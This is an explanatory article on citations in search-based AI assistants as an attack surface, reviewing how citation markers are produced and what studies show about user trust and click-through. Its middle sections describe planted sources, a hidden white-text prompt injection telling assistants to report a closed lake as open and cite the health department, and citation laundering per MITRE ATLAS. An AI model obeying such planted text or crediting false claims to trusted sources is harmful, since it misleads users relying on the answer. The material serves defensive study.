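# Citations as an attack surface in AI assistants that search for their answers

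## What is a citation in an AI answer, and what can be wrong with it?

A retrieval-augmented assistant is an AI system that fetches documents, from the web or a private collection, and writes its answer from them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot work this way when they search before answering. Developers build such systems because a language model on its own has no information about events after its training and sometimes produces fluent but unsupported statements, called hallucinations. Fetched documents help with both problems. They also let the assistant attach citations, which are markers or links that credit a statement to a source, so that readers can check the statement.

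Citations are also a target for outsiders. Anyone who wants an assistant to repeat a falsehood would like a respectable link to appear beside it, and anyone can write many of the kinds of documents that assistants fetch. Whether this works depends on how the assistant produces its citations, a process less rigorous than a reader might assume from the finished link.

### From the question to the link

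Take an invented case. It is August, and someone asks an assistant whether they can swim in Orrin Lake this week.

In Google's documented procedure for its Gemini models, the model first decides whether a search would help and then writes one or more queries, here perhaps "Orrin Lake swimming" and "Orrin Lake water quality August". The search returns a few dozen passages, which is too many. This whole design is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. A 2026 survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, explains that most systems reorder and trim the passages at this point because they are noisy and repetitive, and because models make poor use of material in the middle of a long text. Suppose three passages remain. One is a county health department notice closing the lake to swimming until 1 September because of bacteria, another is a hiking club's guide to the lakeside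 path, and the third is from the website of a campsite on the shore.

Software now labels the passages 1, 2 and 3 and pastes them into the model's context, the text the model works from, along with the question and the developer's instructions. The model receives all of this as one continuous stretch of text. It writes "The county has closed Orrin Lake to swimming until 1 September", followed by marker 1. Software finds the marker, looks up passage 1 and displays a link to the county's site. In Google's example, about the winner of the Euro 2024 football championship, the answer has two sentences, and the system links one to an Al Jazeera address and the other to a UEFA address.

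In some products, a citation is only a passage that the search returned. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Show source citations in responses* displays these passages with the answer as "citations", but doesn't connect any of them to a particular claim.

### Where the marker comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it computes from all the text so far. In the dominant design, the citation marker is also generated this way, as "an ordinary decoded token" (Guo, 2026, *CiteShade*). In OpenAI's guide for developers, *Citation Formatting*, the developer gives each passage an ID, defines a marker format and asks the model to generate markers in that format. OpenAI recommends particular characters for the markers because they closely match those in its models' training. The instructions to the model include the rule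 "Never invent source IDs", but OpenAI's sample program, which extracts the markers from the finished text, does not enforce it. The program checks that an ID consists of permitted characters and leaves it to the developer's own code to look up whether the source exists.

Nothing forces the citation marker to point to the document that produced the claim, though it often will. The model generates "until 1 September" from everything in its context and its training, then generates the marker 1 because that is likely to come next.

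Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see what drives the choice to cite. They asked it simple factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured changes in the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence with a full stop. It mattered a great deal whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the point where it produces the answer mattered less than they had expected. They infer that citing can run as a separate process alongside answering. The study tested one small model on single-fact questions, so larger systems may well behave differently, and its method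 locates the parts that matter without tracing how they connect. Still, an attacker can imitate a source that gets cited for mentioning the right name.

The alternative to citing while writing is to add citations after the draft is finished. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two designs and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, adding citations afterwards covered 74% of the sources that should have been cited and scored 75% on correctness, while citing during writing covered 27% and scored 94%.

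Neither design establishes where a claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider citations unfaithful by design when a new search supplies them after the answer is complete, because that search had no part in writing the answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another kind of second pass, which traces sources through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. This method at least examines the process that produced the answer, but it requires extra computation.

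### Four questions about one citation

A reader could ask four separate questions about the health department link in the earlier sentence about the lake.

A citation can point to a source that doesn't exist. This would have happened if the marker had been 7, with only three passages in the context, or if the model had credited an "Orrin Lake Water Bulletin" that nobody ever published. Wallat and colleagues consider this failure relatively easy to spot, and note that it was common in early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search. Software can also prevent it. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for this feature in its Claude models, describes a system that splits documents into sentences and converts the model's markers into exact locations in them. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents".

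*Citation support* means that the cited source contains evidence for the statement beside it. If the assistant had written that the lake was closed until October, the notice would still exist but would not support the sentence. An automatic test for citation support, called a *support check*, is appealing largely because it needs only the claim and the cited text. Some authors call citation support "faithfulness", but that word has a different meaning below.

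*Citation faithfulness* means that the cited source led the model to make the statement. Suppose the model's training data contained years of local news about August closures, and the model would have written the same sentence without any documents. If it then attaches marker 1 because the notice happens to agree, the citation is unfaithful, even though the output is identical to that of a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and give the example of a model that would name Berlin as the capital of Germany anyway and cites a document that confirms it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found about one citation in seven unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

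Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document has a causal effect on the statement. It seems better to separate support from faithfulness, because a document can cause a statement that it does not contain. For example, a misreading of the notice might have produced "until October". Text that the model cannot cite can also shape an answer. Anthropic lets developers send a title and a note with each document, and the model receives both but cannot cite from them.

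Where a claim came from can matter even when the cited source exists and agrees with it. For the swimmer, it perhaps doesn't matter this time. But when something other than the cited source is producing the claims, a reader who checks that source is checking the wrong thing, and an operator who corrects or removes it doesn't change the claims.

A cited source may not deserve belief. For example, a campsite's page might say that the lake reopened on 1 July, leading the assistant to answer "Orrin Lake is open for swimming" with a link to the page. The page exists, contains the claim and is where the assistant got it, but the claim is false. No check of the connection between the answer and the source will reveal the error, because that connection is sound. Finding the error takes knowledge of the lake or the campsite. An answer can also be true while its citation is bad, as it would be if an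 assistant gave the right closing date but credited the hiking club.

### Someone who can write one page

Suppose the campsite's owner posted the false announcement on purpose, to save the August bookings. The owner can edit one page, but has no access to the model, the search software, the user's question or the county's website. Guo assumes nearly the same attacker, who controls a single source while at least one other source still supports the correct answer. This attacker can also question the assistant and read its replies, as any user can. A person who sends one email or uploads one file is in the same position. An enormous number of people are in this position, though it is a weak one by the standards of computer security.

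*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists email, shared drives and service-desk tickets among the ways an attacker can get text into a system. Text that arrives this way can stay for a long time and affect many users. A *planted source* is a page, post or file that an attacker has written or altered so that an assistant will retrieve it.

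A planted source can contain a false statement, as the campsite's page does. It can also contain a *prompt injection*, which is text that the model obeys as if it were an instruction. The owner might add white text on a white background telling AI assistants to report the lake as open and to cite the health department. This can work because the developer's instructions and the retrieved passages arrive in the same stretch of text, and models do not reliably keep them apart. ATLAS also mentions tiny type, hidden elements of web pages and file metadata as hiding places. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, reported that researchers at the security firm Permiso found that text inside an email was enough to manipulate Copilot's summaries. The right defence depends on the kind of planted source, because a filter that looks for hidden commands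 will not detect a false statement.

### Three ways to abuse a citation

ATLAS has had an entry for citations, AML.T0067.000, since March 2025. The security company Zenity contributed it. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the case behind it, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot gave a user the attacker's bank details while referring to a reputable file. The entry lists three variants: the wrong citation, the made-up citation, and the right citation for data that the attacker supplied. In the Orrin Lake example, where the assistant reports that the lake is open, these variants fail different questions.

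| Variant | Source credited | Exists? | Supports the claim? | Produced the claim? | Deserves belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | The health department's notice | Yes | **No** | **No**, the campsite's page did | Yes |
| Invented citation | A "Water Bulletin" that nobody published | **No** | **No**, there is no text | **No** | **No**, there is nothing to believe |
| Right citation, attacker's data | The campsite's page | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

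The wrong citation relies on the health department's reputation, and the attacker wants the "Yes" in its last column. In *citation laundering*, an attacker makes an assistant credit a false claim to a trusted source that does not contain it. Guo has done this in the laboratory without any hidden instruction.

An invented citation should be the easiest to catch, since software can compare the marker with the list of retrieved passages. On the open web, however, attackers can find out which web addresses or software packages models tend to make up and then create them, which ATLAS describes under a separate heading. The invented source then exists and the attacker controls it, so the case belongs in the bottom row of the table.

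The bottom row is awkward because nothing is wrong with how the answer cites its source. Guo says the ATLAS entry includes a fourth variant, "authority bias", but the July 2026 release of the catalogue lists only these three. MITRE grades the technique "Demonstrated", one level below the "Realized" grade it gives to, for example, jailbreaks.

### What makes a safeguard a security control

Developers usually judge citations by running the assistant on a large set of ordinary questions and counting how many citations hold up. A good average is useful evidence of quality, but weak evidence that citations can serve as a *security control*, meaning a safeguard that still works when an attacker knows about it and tries to get around it. As Guo writes, "A defense must be evaluated against an attacker who knows it exists."

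Suppose a check stops 95% of false claims. It would let through one honest error in twenty, which many operators would accept. But the campsite's owner can try twenty versions of the page. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With fifty versions, it would be about 92%. Independence is a crude assumption, so the owner's real chance of success can't be worked out from the 95% alone. The check might reject every version for the same reason, which would make these figures too high, or the owner might learn from each rejection, which would make them too low.

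A planted source could interfere with one of the two safeguards against invented sources, but not the other. OpenAI's instruction never to invent source IDs probably reduces the number of invented ones, but it is text in the model's context, where a planted source can add competing text. Anthropic's software copies the quoted words from the stored document, so the quotation is genuine however the attacker phrases the page. This ensures only that the quoted text exists, so the campsite's sentence about 1 July would still come back as an exact quotation.

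## Do citations make people trust answers regardless of accuracy?

The owner of the Orrin Lake campsite gains from a respectable link only if it makes swimmers believe the answer more. Several research teams have looked for this effect. Summarizing their results as "citations make people trust AI answers regardless of accuracy" combines two different effects.

*Trust despite a bad citation* means that readers trust an answer whose link is broken or leads to an unrelated page about as much as they would with a good link. *Trust despite a wrong answer* means that readers believe a false statement more because it has a link. A citation can be bad even when the answer is right, like the hiking club's link beside the correct closing date, or it can support a wrong answer, like the campsite's link.

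An attacker who launders a claim needs readers to believe something false and not be put off by a cited source that doesn't contain it. An attacker whose own page gets the citation only needs readers to trust a wrong answer. Most of the evidence concerns bad citations. One large experiment varied whether the answer was right but not the quality of the sources.

### Random links under ordinary answers

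In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) varied the citations but did not manipulate the accuracy of the answers. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online panel, and invited each to ask a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered, and the site cut long answers to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address on mouseover. Some participants got valid citations, and others got random ones drawn from the links for other people's questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

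The site produced the "valid" citations by sending each finished answer to Google and attaching the top results. The citations therefore had no part in producing the answer, and the researchers do not report checking that the pages supported it. The study compared Google's top results for the answer with pages that belonged to some other question.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. These averages differed by more than chance would be likely to produce (analysis of variance, F(2,3037) = 10.23, p < 0.001), but the difference between one citation and five was not significant. In a separate regression that controlled for age, education, politics and other traits, participants trusted answers with citations 0.394 points more than answers without them, and answers with random citations 0.268 points less than answers with valid ones. They also trusted answers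 to factual questions 0.374 points more than other answers, so the kind of question mattered about as much as whether the answer had citations.

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues write that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the body of the paper doesn't support this. They compared random citations with no citations only once, and only for answers whose citations a participant had checked with the mouse. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This is also a poor test of the claim, because people who check a citation are the most likely to notice that it has nothing to do with the answer.

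Adding the regression's two coefficients gives a better guess. The sum, 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126, would put an answer with random citations about an eighth of a point above an answer with none. The paper gives no standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) for this sum. The number and spread of the ratings suggest it is around 0.1, so the true gain could easily be zero.

The penalty for random links is odd because participants had to move the mouse over a link to see where it led, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers. In the other nine in ten, random and valid citations looked the same. To account for the whole penalty, the checked answers would have to score almost three points lower than the rest, but checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points below cited answers overall.

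Chance may explain much of what remains. Different people saw the random and the valid links, and the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people (hence the 3,037 in the test statistic). This makes any difference between groups look more certain than it is, including the main difference between citations and no citations.

### The same words with one bad link

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment that also varied the citations but not the accuracy of the answers. Their 4,927 participants, sampled to represent US adults, each rated nine answers written by Google's AI search feature on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 814 people saw the answers with all references removed, and another group of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable,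 unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged these five ratings to measure trust.

References raised trust only slightly, by 0.091 points with a standard error of 0.020, and raised willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. For another group, Li and Aral colour-coded the statements that Google's search could or couldn't back up, and this lowered trust by 0.157. They also used a computer to reassign participants to groups at random 500 times, to see how often chance alone would produce an effect as large. This gave p = 0.030 for trust. The effect of references on trust is probably real, but less certain than it would appear from the small standard error.

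Participants in the references group saw some answers whose references were all valid and some that contained an invalid one. The invalid reference lowered trust by 0.021 points (standard error 0.014), which is not significantly different from zero. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the loss would be about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references add. Participants showed no sign of noticing the invalid references, even though Li and Aral had warned everyone at the start that some of the information might be fictitious. An invalid reference also made no detectable difference when it appeared in the first answer, where participants spent the most time.

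Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are wrong or hallucinated. This goes somewhat further than their experiment, which replaced only one reference in each altered answer and left the rest unchanged. Readers might well react differently to an answer whose every link fails.

Seven of the nine answers had an altered version, five with a broken link in place of the original reference and two with a working link to an irrelevant page. The estimate for broken links is fairly precise. The estimate for irrelevant pages is −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, so the 95% range runs from about −0.14 to +0.12. That range includes a loss as large as the whole effect of adding references. Citation laundering usually involves a working link to a real page, so the experiment is least precise about the case that matters most to an attacker.

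References significantly increased trust on only three of the nine questions, which covered jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police and government policy against inflation. The increase was not significant for gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy, universal healthcare, adult vaccine schedules or the harms of climate change. People may already hold firm views on most of those six subjects, in which case a link would have little effect on their trust. Dividing the data nine ways also weakens each test, so the experiment may have missed small effects on some subjects.

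### What people vote for

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided who saw which citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for patterns in people's choices between answers to real questions, without varying the citations or the accuracy. A visitor to a public website typed a question, two anonymous assistants with web search replied side by side, and the visitor could vote for the better reply. Over seven weeks, the site gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes.

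To analyse the votes they used the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each assistant a strength and predicts the winner from the difference in strengths. They added a term for differences between the two replies:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β·d))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two assistants, d is the standardized difference between their replies in some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with the votes. A positive β means that replies with more of the feature tend to win. β was 0.209 for the number of cited sources and 0.334 for length.

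Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model split the replies in about 800 conversations into claims and label each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two assistants are equally strong, the formula gives a reply with a one-unit lead in either kind of citation about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

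This result is consistent with people trusting answers despite bad citations, and Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway users, though they describe their analysis as purely correlational. The result could also reflect how much each reply covers. A reply with many irrelevant citations is likely to have many citations and claims overall, so it may cover more of what the visitor wanted to know. A visitor who votes for it because of its coverage raises the coefficient for irrelevant citations without having looked at any of them. That can't happen in Li and Aral's experiment, where everyone read the same words.

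The labels add some uncertainty. Miroyan and colleagues found that the "irrelevant" group includes sources on related subjects and claims that go slightly beyond what the page says, which even an attentive reader might forgive. Votes also measure which of two replies people preferred, not whether they believed either.

The result on contradicting citations is probably the most relevant to the attacker at Orrin Lake. If an assistant says the lake is open and links to the county's closure notice, the citation contradicts the claim. Search Arena gives no evidence that such citations win or lose votes. Visitors also didn't reliably favour the most established sources. Replies that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, while those that cited social media or community blogs did slightly better. Miroyan and colleagues think Wikipedia citations may do worse because the articles are long,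 broad and poorly suited to questions about current events.

### When the voters are researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same side-by-side voting for questions about scientific literature, again without varying anything. Its initial voters were 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and experience with AI literature tools, and who received an hour of training before voting. The site removed bold type, bullet points and similar formatting so that voters would judge the content.

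These voters cared whether citations were right. The coefficient was +0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant to the claim or contradicted it. The number of citations hardly mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 in Search Arena. Zhao and colleagues present this as a clear difference from Search Arena, and it is the best evidence that some people reward good citations and punish bad ones.

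The two results aren't fully comparable, however, because Miroyan and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations separately, while Zhao and colleagues combined them. If the researchers strongly disliked contradictions, the combined figure could be negative even if they were as forgiving of irrelevant citations as everyone else.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which 31 PhD-level annotators judged answers to research questions. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. Their model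 also controlled for answer length, the amount of content found in only one of the answers, and differences between assistants, subjects and types of question.

The researchers preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. In the SciArena votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's lead in citation diversity went with a 1.8-percentage-point rise in its chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point fall. In ResearchQA the figures were +11.7 and −6.5, but they come from a small sample that compares only two models.

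Some ResearchQA answers also have a numbered marker with no entry in the reference list, or an entry with no marker. A one-standard-deviation increase in such mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point fall in the chance of winning. So these readers did penalise one kind of faulty citation, but anyone can see this fault without opening a source, and an attacker who launders a claim through a real page would not produce it.

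Zhao and colleagues found a slight preference for more citations, while Hou and colleagues, using a different statistical model on largely the same votes, found a preference for fewer. A likely reason is that answers with more citations also tend to cite more different sources. Once the model includes a separate term for source diversity, a higher count mostly means citing the same papers again, which readers may find tiresome. If a coefficient can change sign this way, the 0.27 for irrelevant citations in Search Arena might also change considerably with a few more controls.

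### When the answer itself is wrong

Two of the answers in Li and Aral's experiment were wrong by accident. Google's answer on how governments fight inflation included measures for fighting *deflation*, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Its answer on adult vaccines gave a much narrower age range for a booster than the article it cited. References significantly raised trust in the inflation answer but not in the vaccine answer. The inflation answer is therefore one case of citations making people trust a partly false answer more, but without a corrected version for comparison, we can't tell whether references raise trust in false answers as much as in true ones.

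In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a pushed block or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water it daily, and the wrong starting dose was five times the right one.

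They also varied what appeared with the answer. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw a row of source icons, one of several displays of the chatbot's confidence, or source icons combined with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". They did not vary the quality of the sources, and nobody could open them because the chatbot's response was shown as a screenshot. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether people trust wrong answers, but not about whether they trust answers with bad citations.

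In a study by Warren and colleagues, people barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a 5-point scale of perceived accuracy, right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. What appeared with the answer made even less difference. Answers shown with only source icons had the highest average, 3.79, but no two displays differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Source icons scored higher on trust than a percentage showing the chatbot's confidence, but not significantly higher than showing nothing.

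Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right and asked them to rate their trust again. The display no longer had an effect, and the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew to almost two standard deviations. People were willing to change their minds when told the truth, but a swimmer who reads that Orrin Lake is open isn't then told whether it is. The earlier ratings are therefore closer to ordinary use, and in those, participants trusted right and wrong answers nearly equally.

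Warren and colleagues would probably have missed an effect the size of Li and Aral's, so their experiment does not show that sources have no effect. The paper's statistics imply that only about 1,040 participants saw either source icons alone or nothing, so perhaps 520 saw each. With groups of that size, the standard error on the difference between them is about 0.06 standard deviations, while Li and Aral's effect is about 0.08. The comparisons between displays also pool right and wrong answers, so they do not isolate the effect of source icons when the answer is false.

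### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing studies with quite different designs.

| Study | Varied the citations? | Varied whether the answer was right? | Who judged | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Yes, number and relevance | No | Online panel | Trust rating |
| Li and Aral | Yes, presence and one bad link | No | US adults | Trust rating |
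| Miroyan and colleagues | No | No | Website visitors | Vote between two replies |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | Researchers | Vote between two replies |
| Hou and colleagues | No | No | Researchers, in existing data | Vote between two replies |
| Warren and colleagues | Presence of source icons only | **Yes** | US adults who use AI | Ratings of accuracy and trust |

The results of the three experiments differ less than their abstracts suggest when the effects are put on a common scale, in standard deviations of the ratings. Citations raised trust by about 0.17 standard deviations in Ding and colleagues' experiment and about 0.08 in Li and Aral's. Warren and colleagues' result is compatible with an effect of this size or with none. All of these effects are small by the usual conventions for such experiments.

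The sharper conflict is between Search Arena, where irrelevant citations were associated with winning, and SciArena, where irrelevant or contradicting ones were associated with losing. Expertise may explain the difference. A researcher who knows the field can often tell from a paper's title and authors that it doesn't belong beside a claim, while a visitor asking about an unfamiliar subject cannot. Similarly, within a single experiment, Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree and among people who had not worked in technology. But the SciArena voters also differed from the public in having training and knowing that their task was to judge the answers.

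Access to the sources probably matters as well. Hou and colleagues report that the judges in both of their datasets could consult the cited papers, whereas Ding and colleagues' participants saw a web address at most, and Warren and colleagues' saw only icons. People who can't look at a source have to judge the citation by its appearance, and bad citations can look exactly like good ones. Even when people can open the links, they often don't. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues summarise, checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer but didn't end overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI answers.

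The effect of stakes on trust is less clear. Warren and colleagues' participants trusted the medical answers less than the others, regardless of what appeared with them. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users by the same team, 39% said that they double-check when a subject is important or high-stakes. About 95% said that they verify answers sometimes but not always, most commonly by searching online or reviewing the sources the AI provides. These self-reports fit poorly with the experiment. If the medical answers followed its overall pattern, a fivefold overdose seemed only slightly less accurate to participants than the right dose. None of the studies varied what participants stood to lose, and a drug dose differs from advice about a house plant in familiarity as well as danger, so the lower trust in medical answers may not be due to the stakes.

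The results also depend on what researchers asked participants to do. A trust rating applies to a single answer, while a vote between two answers can reflect any difference between them, including length and style. None of the studies measured whether people acted on what they read. Li and Aral came closest by measuring willingness to share.

Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight young AI users suggest how a citation might influence someone who never opens it. One participant said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". If users take a link as a sign of effort, a link to the wrong page would give the same impression until somebody followed it. The same participant had followed links to websites that didn't exist, so people can evidently have this impression despite bad experiences with links.

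### The claim that survives

All six studies support the narrow claim that citations are associated with modest differences in how people rate or choose answers when they haven't been told which answers are right. The direction of the difference depends on who is judging and which feature of the citations the researchers counted. The two experiments that varied citations suggest that they slightly increase trust among the general public. Li and Aral's experiment also indicates that one broken link among the references probably doesn't cancel this increase.

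None of these studies tested whether citations make people trust answers regardless of accuracy. To test that, researchers would need to show people the same false statement with no link, with a link to a page that supports it, and with a link to a trusted page that does not. They would then repeat this with a true statement, for six groups in total. If each person rated one answer, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups would require about 1,600 people per group, or nearly 10,000 in all. Having each person rate several answers, as Li and Aral did, would reduce that number.

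An attacker can benefit from a link without waiting for that experiment. Even if the link raises belief only slightly, the campsite's owner gains when a popular assistant repeats the answer to thousands of people, and pays nothing extra for it. The poor performance of Warren and colleagues' participants may help the owner more than any effect of citations, since it suggests that many readers would find a plausible falsehood about the lake nearly as convincing without a link.

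## Do people open the sources, and does that protect them?

A link that slightly raises trust could still do more good than harm if readers opened it and saw that the source contradicted the false answer.

### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* has the best data on everyday behaviour. It covers all the Google activity in March 2025 of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. Of their 68,879 different searches, 18% produced an AI summary, which Google calls an AI Overview. When a page had a summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

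The 1% figure is probably somewhat low. The researchers couldn't see what had been on each person's screen, so they repeated the searches in April and counted a click only if it led to one of the first three links in the April summary. Google may have shown different links in March, and many summaries have more than three. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a median of eight links across 7,583 summaries. If people clicked all eight equally often, the true rate would be about 2.7%, but that is probably too high because the first three links are the easiest to see.

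Google rejected Pew's findings. A spokesperson said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", according to PPC Land's *google disputes pew study showing ai overviews reduce clicks by half*. In its August 2025 post *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Google described total clicks from Search to websites as "relatively stable" over the year. But it also reported that people are searching more, so the total could hold steady even if hardly anyone opened the links in summaries. Aaron Smith of Pew told the BBC that web analytics firms had found much the same thing as Pew, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*.

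Pew's team has since reanalyzed the March 2025 data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They found that people still clicked fewer ordinary results when a summary appeared, even after accounting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They don't claim that the summary caused this, because nobody assigned summaries at random. Google's complaint about the choice of searches matters more for that comparison than for the 1% figure, which would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to make much difference to an attacker.

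Newer figures mostly measure something other than Pew's 1% click rate. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reports on a study of over 1,000 users, which found that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, also sends fewer clicks to websites. By contrast, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of those features to see what it would lose. The 21% is compatible with a 1% click rate. If a site appears in 100,000 AI answers and gets 1,000 clicks from them, plus 3,800 from ordinary listings, about 21% of its clicks come from AI. *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) gives figures from the research company GWI, in which 50% of daily AI Overview users click sources, against 14% of occasional users. If those are shares of people who ever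 click, they don't conflict with Pew's figure either, because someone who opens one source in a hundred summaries would count as a person who clicks.

All of this evidence concerns Google. There is much less on chat assistants, and the most direct comes from a study of 12 undergraduates. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports how they put questions to nine assistants and judged the accuracy of the answers. They hovered over references and clicked them most often with ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. With so few participants, one person who habitually checks sources could change these rates considerably. But the students had been asked to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged checking, and the hover rate was also low in Ding and colleagues' larger experiment, at about one cited answer in ten.

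People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. They may be telling the truth, since people don't act on most of what they look up, and they can double-check without opening the assistant's link.

### What happened to people who checked

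Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults eight two-choice questions each, chosen because most people get them wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a made-up assistant called Theta, then gave their own final answer. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations, one per question.

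| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources reduced overreliance by ten percentage points when there was no explanation and by about six when there was one. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong, unless the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people and concluded that this was over two thirds. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so some of that gap may be due to the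 questions.

These results look more favourable to citations than those of the trust experiments, but they are consistent with them. Sources also made Kim and colleagues' participants more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a 7-point scale, against 4.92 with neither sources nor explanation). But the quality of the sources differed. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that mostly contained accurate information, so the pages tended to contradict Theta when it was wrong. They warn that junk sources or broken links might make matters worse.

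Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants opened a source in 26% of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no sources to open. Opening a source was associated with better answers, but nearly two thirds of the people who opened one still gave Theta's wrong answer. Perhaps they opened one of the three pages and missed the relevant sentence.

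Nobody was assigned to click, so the gain from clicking may also partly reflect differences between people who clicked and people who didn't. Taking the figures at face value, people who clicked account for a little over half of the improvement that sources brought on wrong answers. The rest comes from people who opened no sources, and by a rough calculation it is small enough to be due to chance.

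Looking things up helped less in a more realistic experiment. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. The number of ordinary web pages someone visited had no detectable relationship with their accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted them more, so the difference may come from the kind of person who uses those tools.

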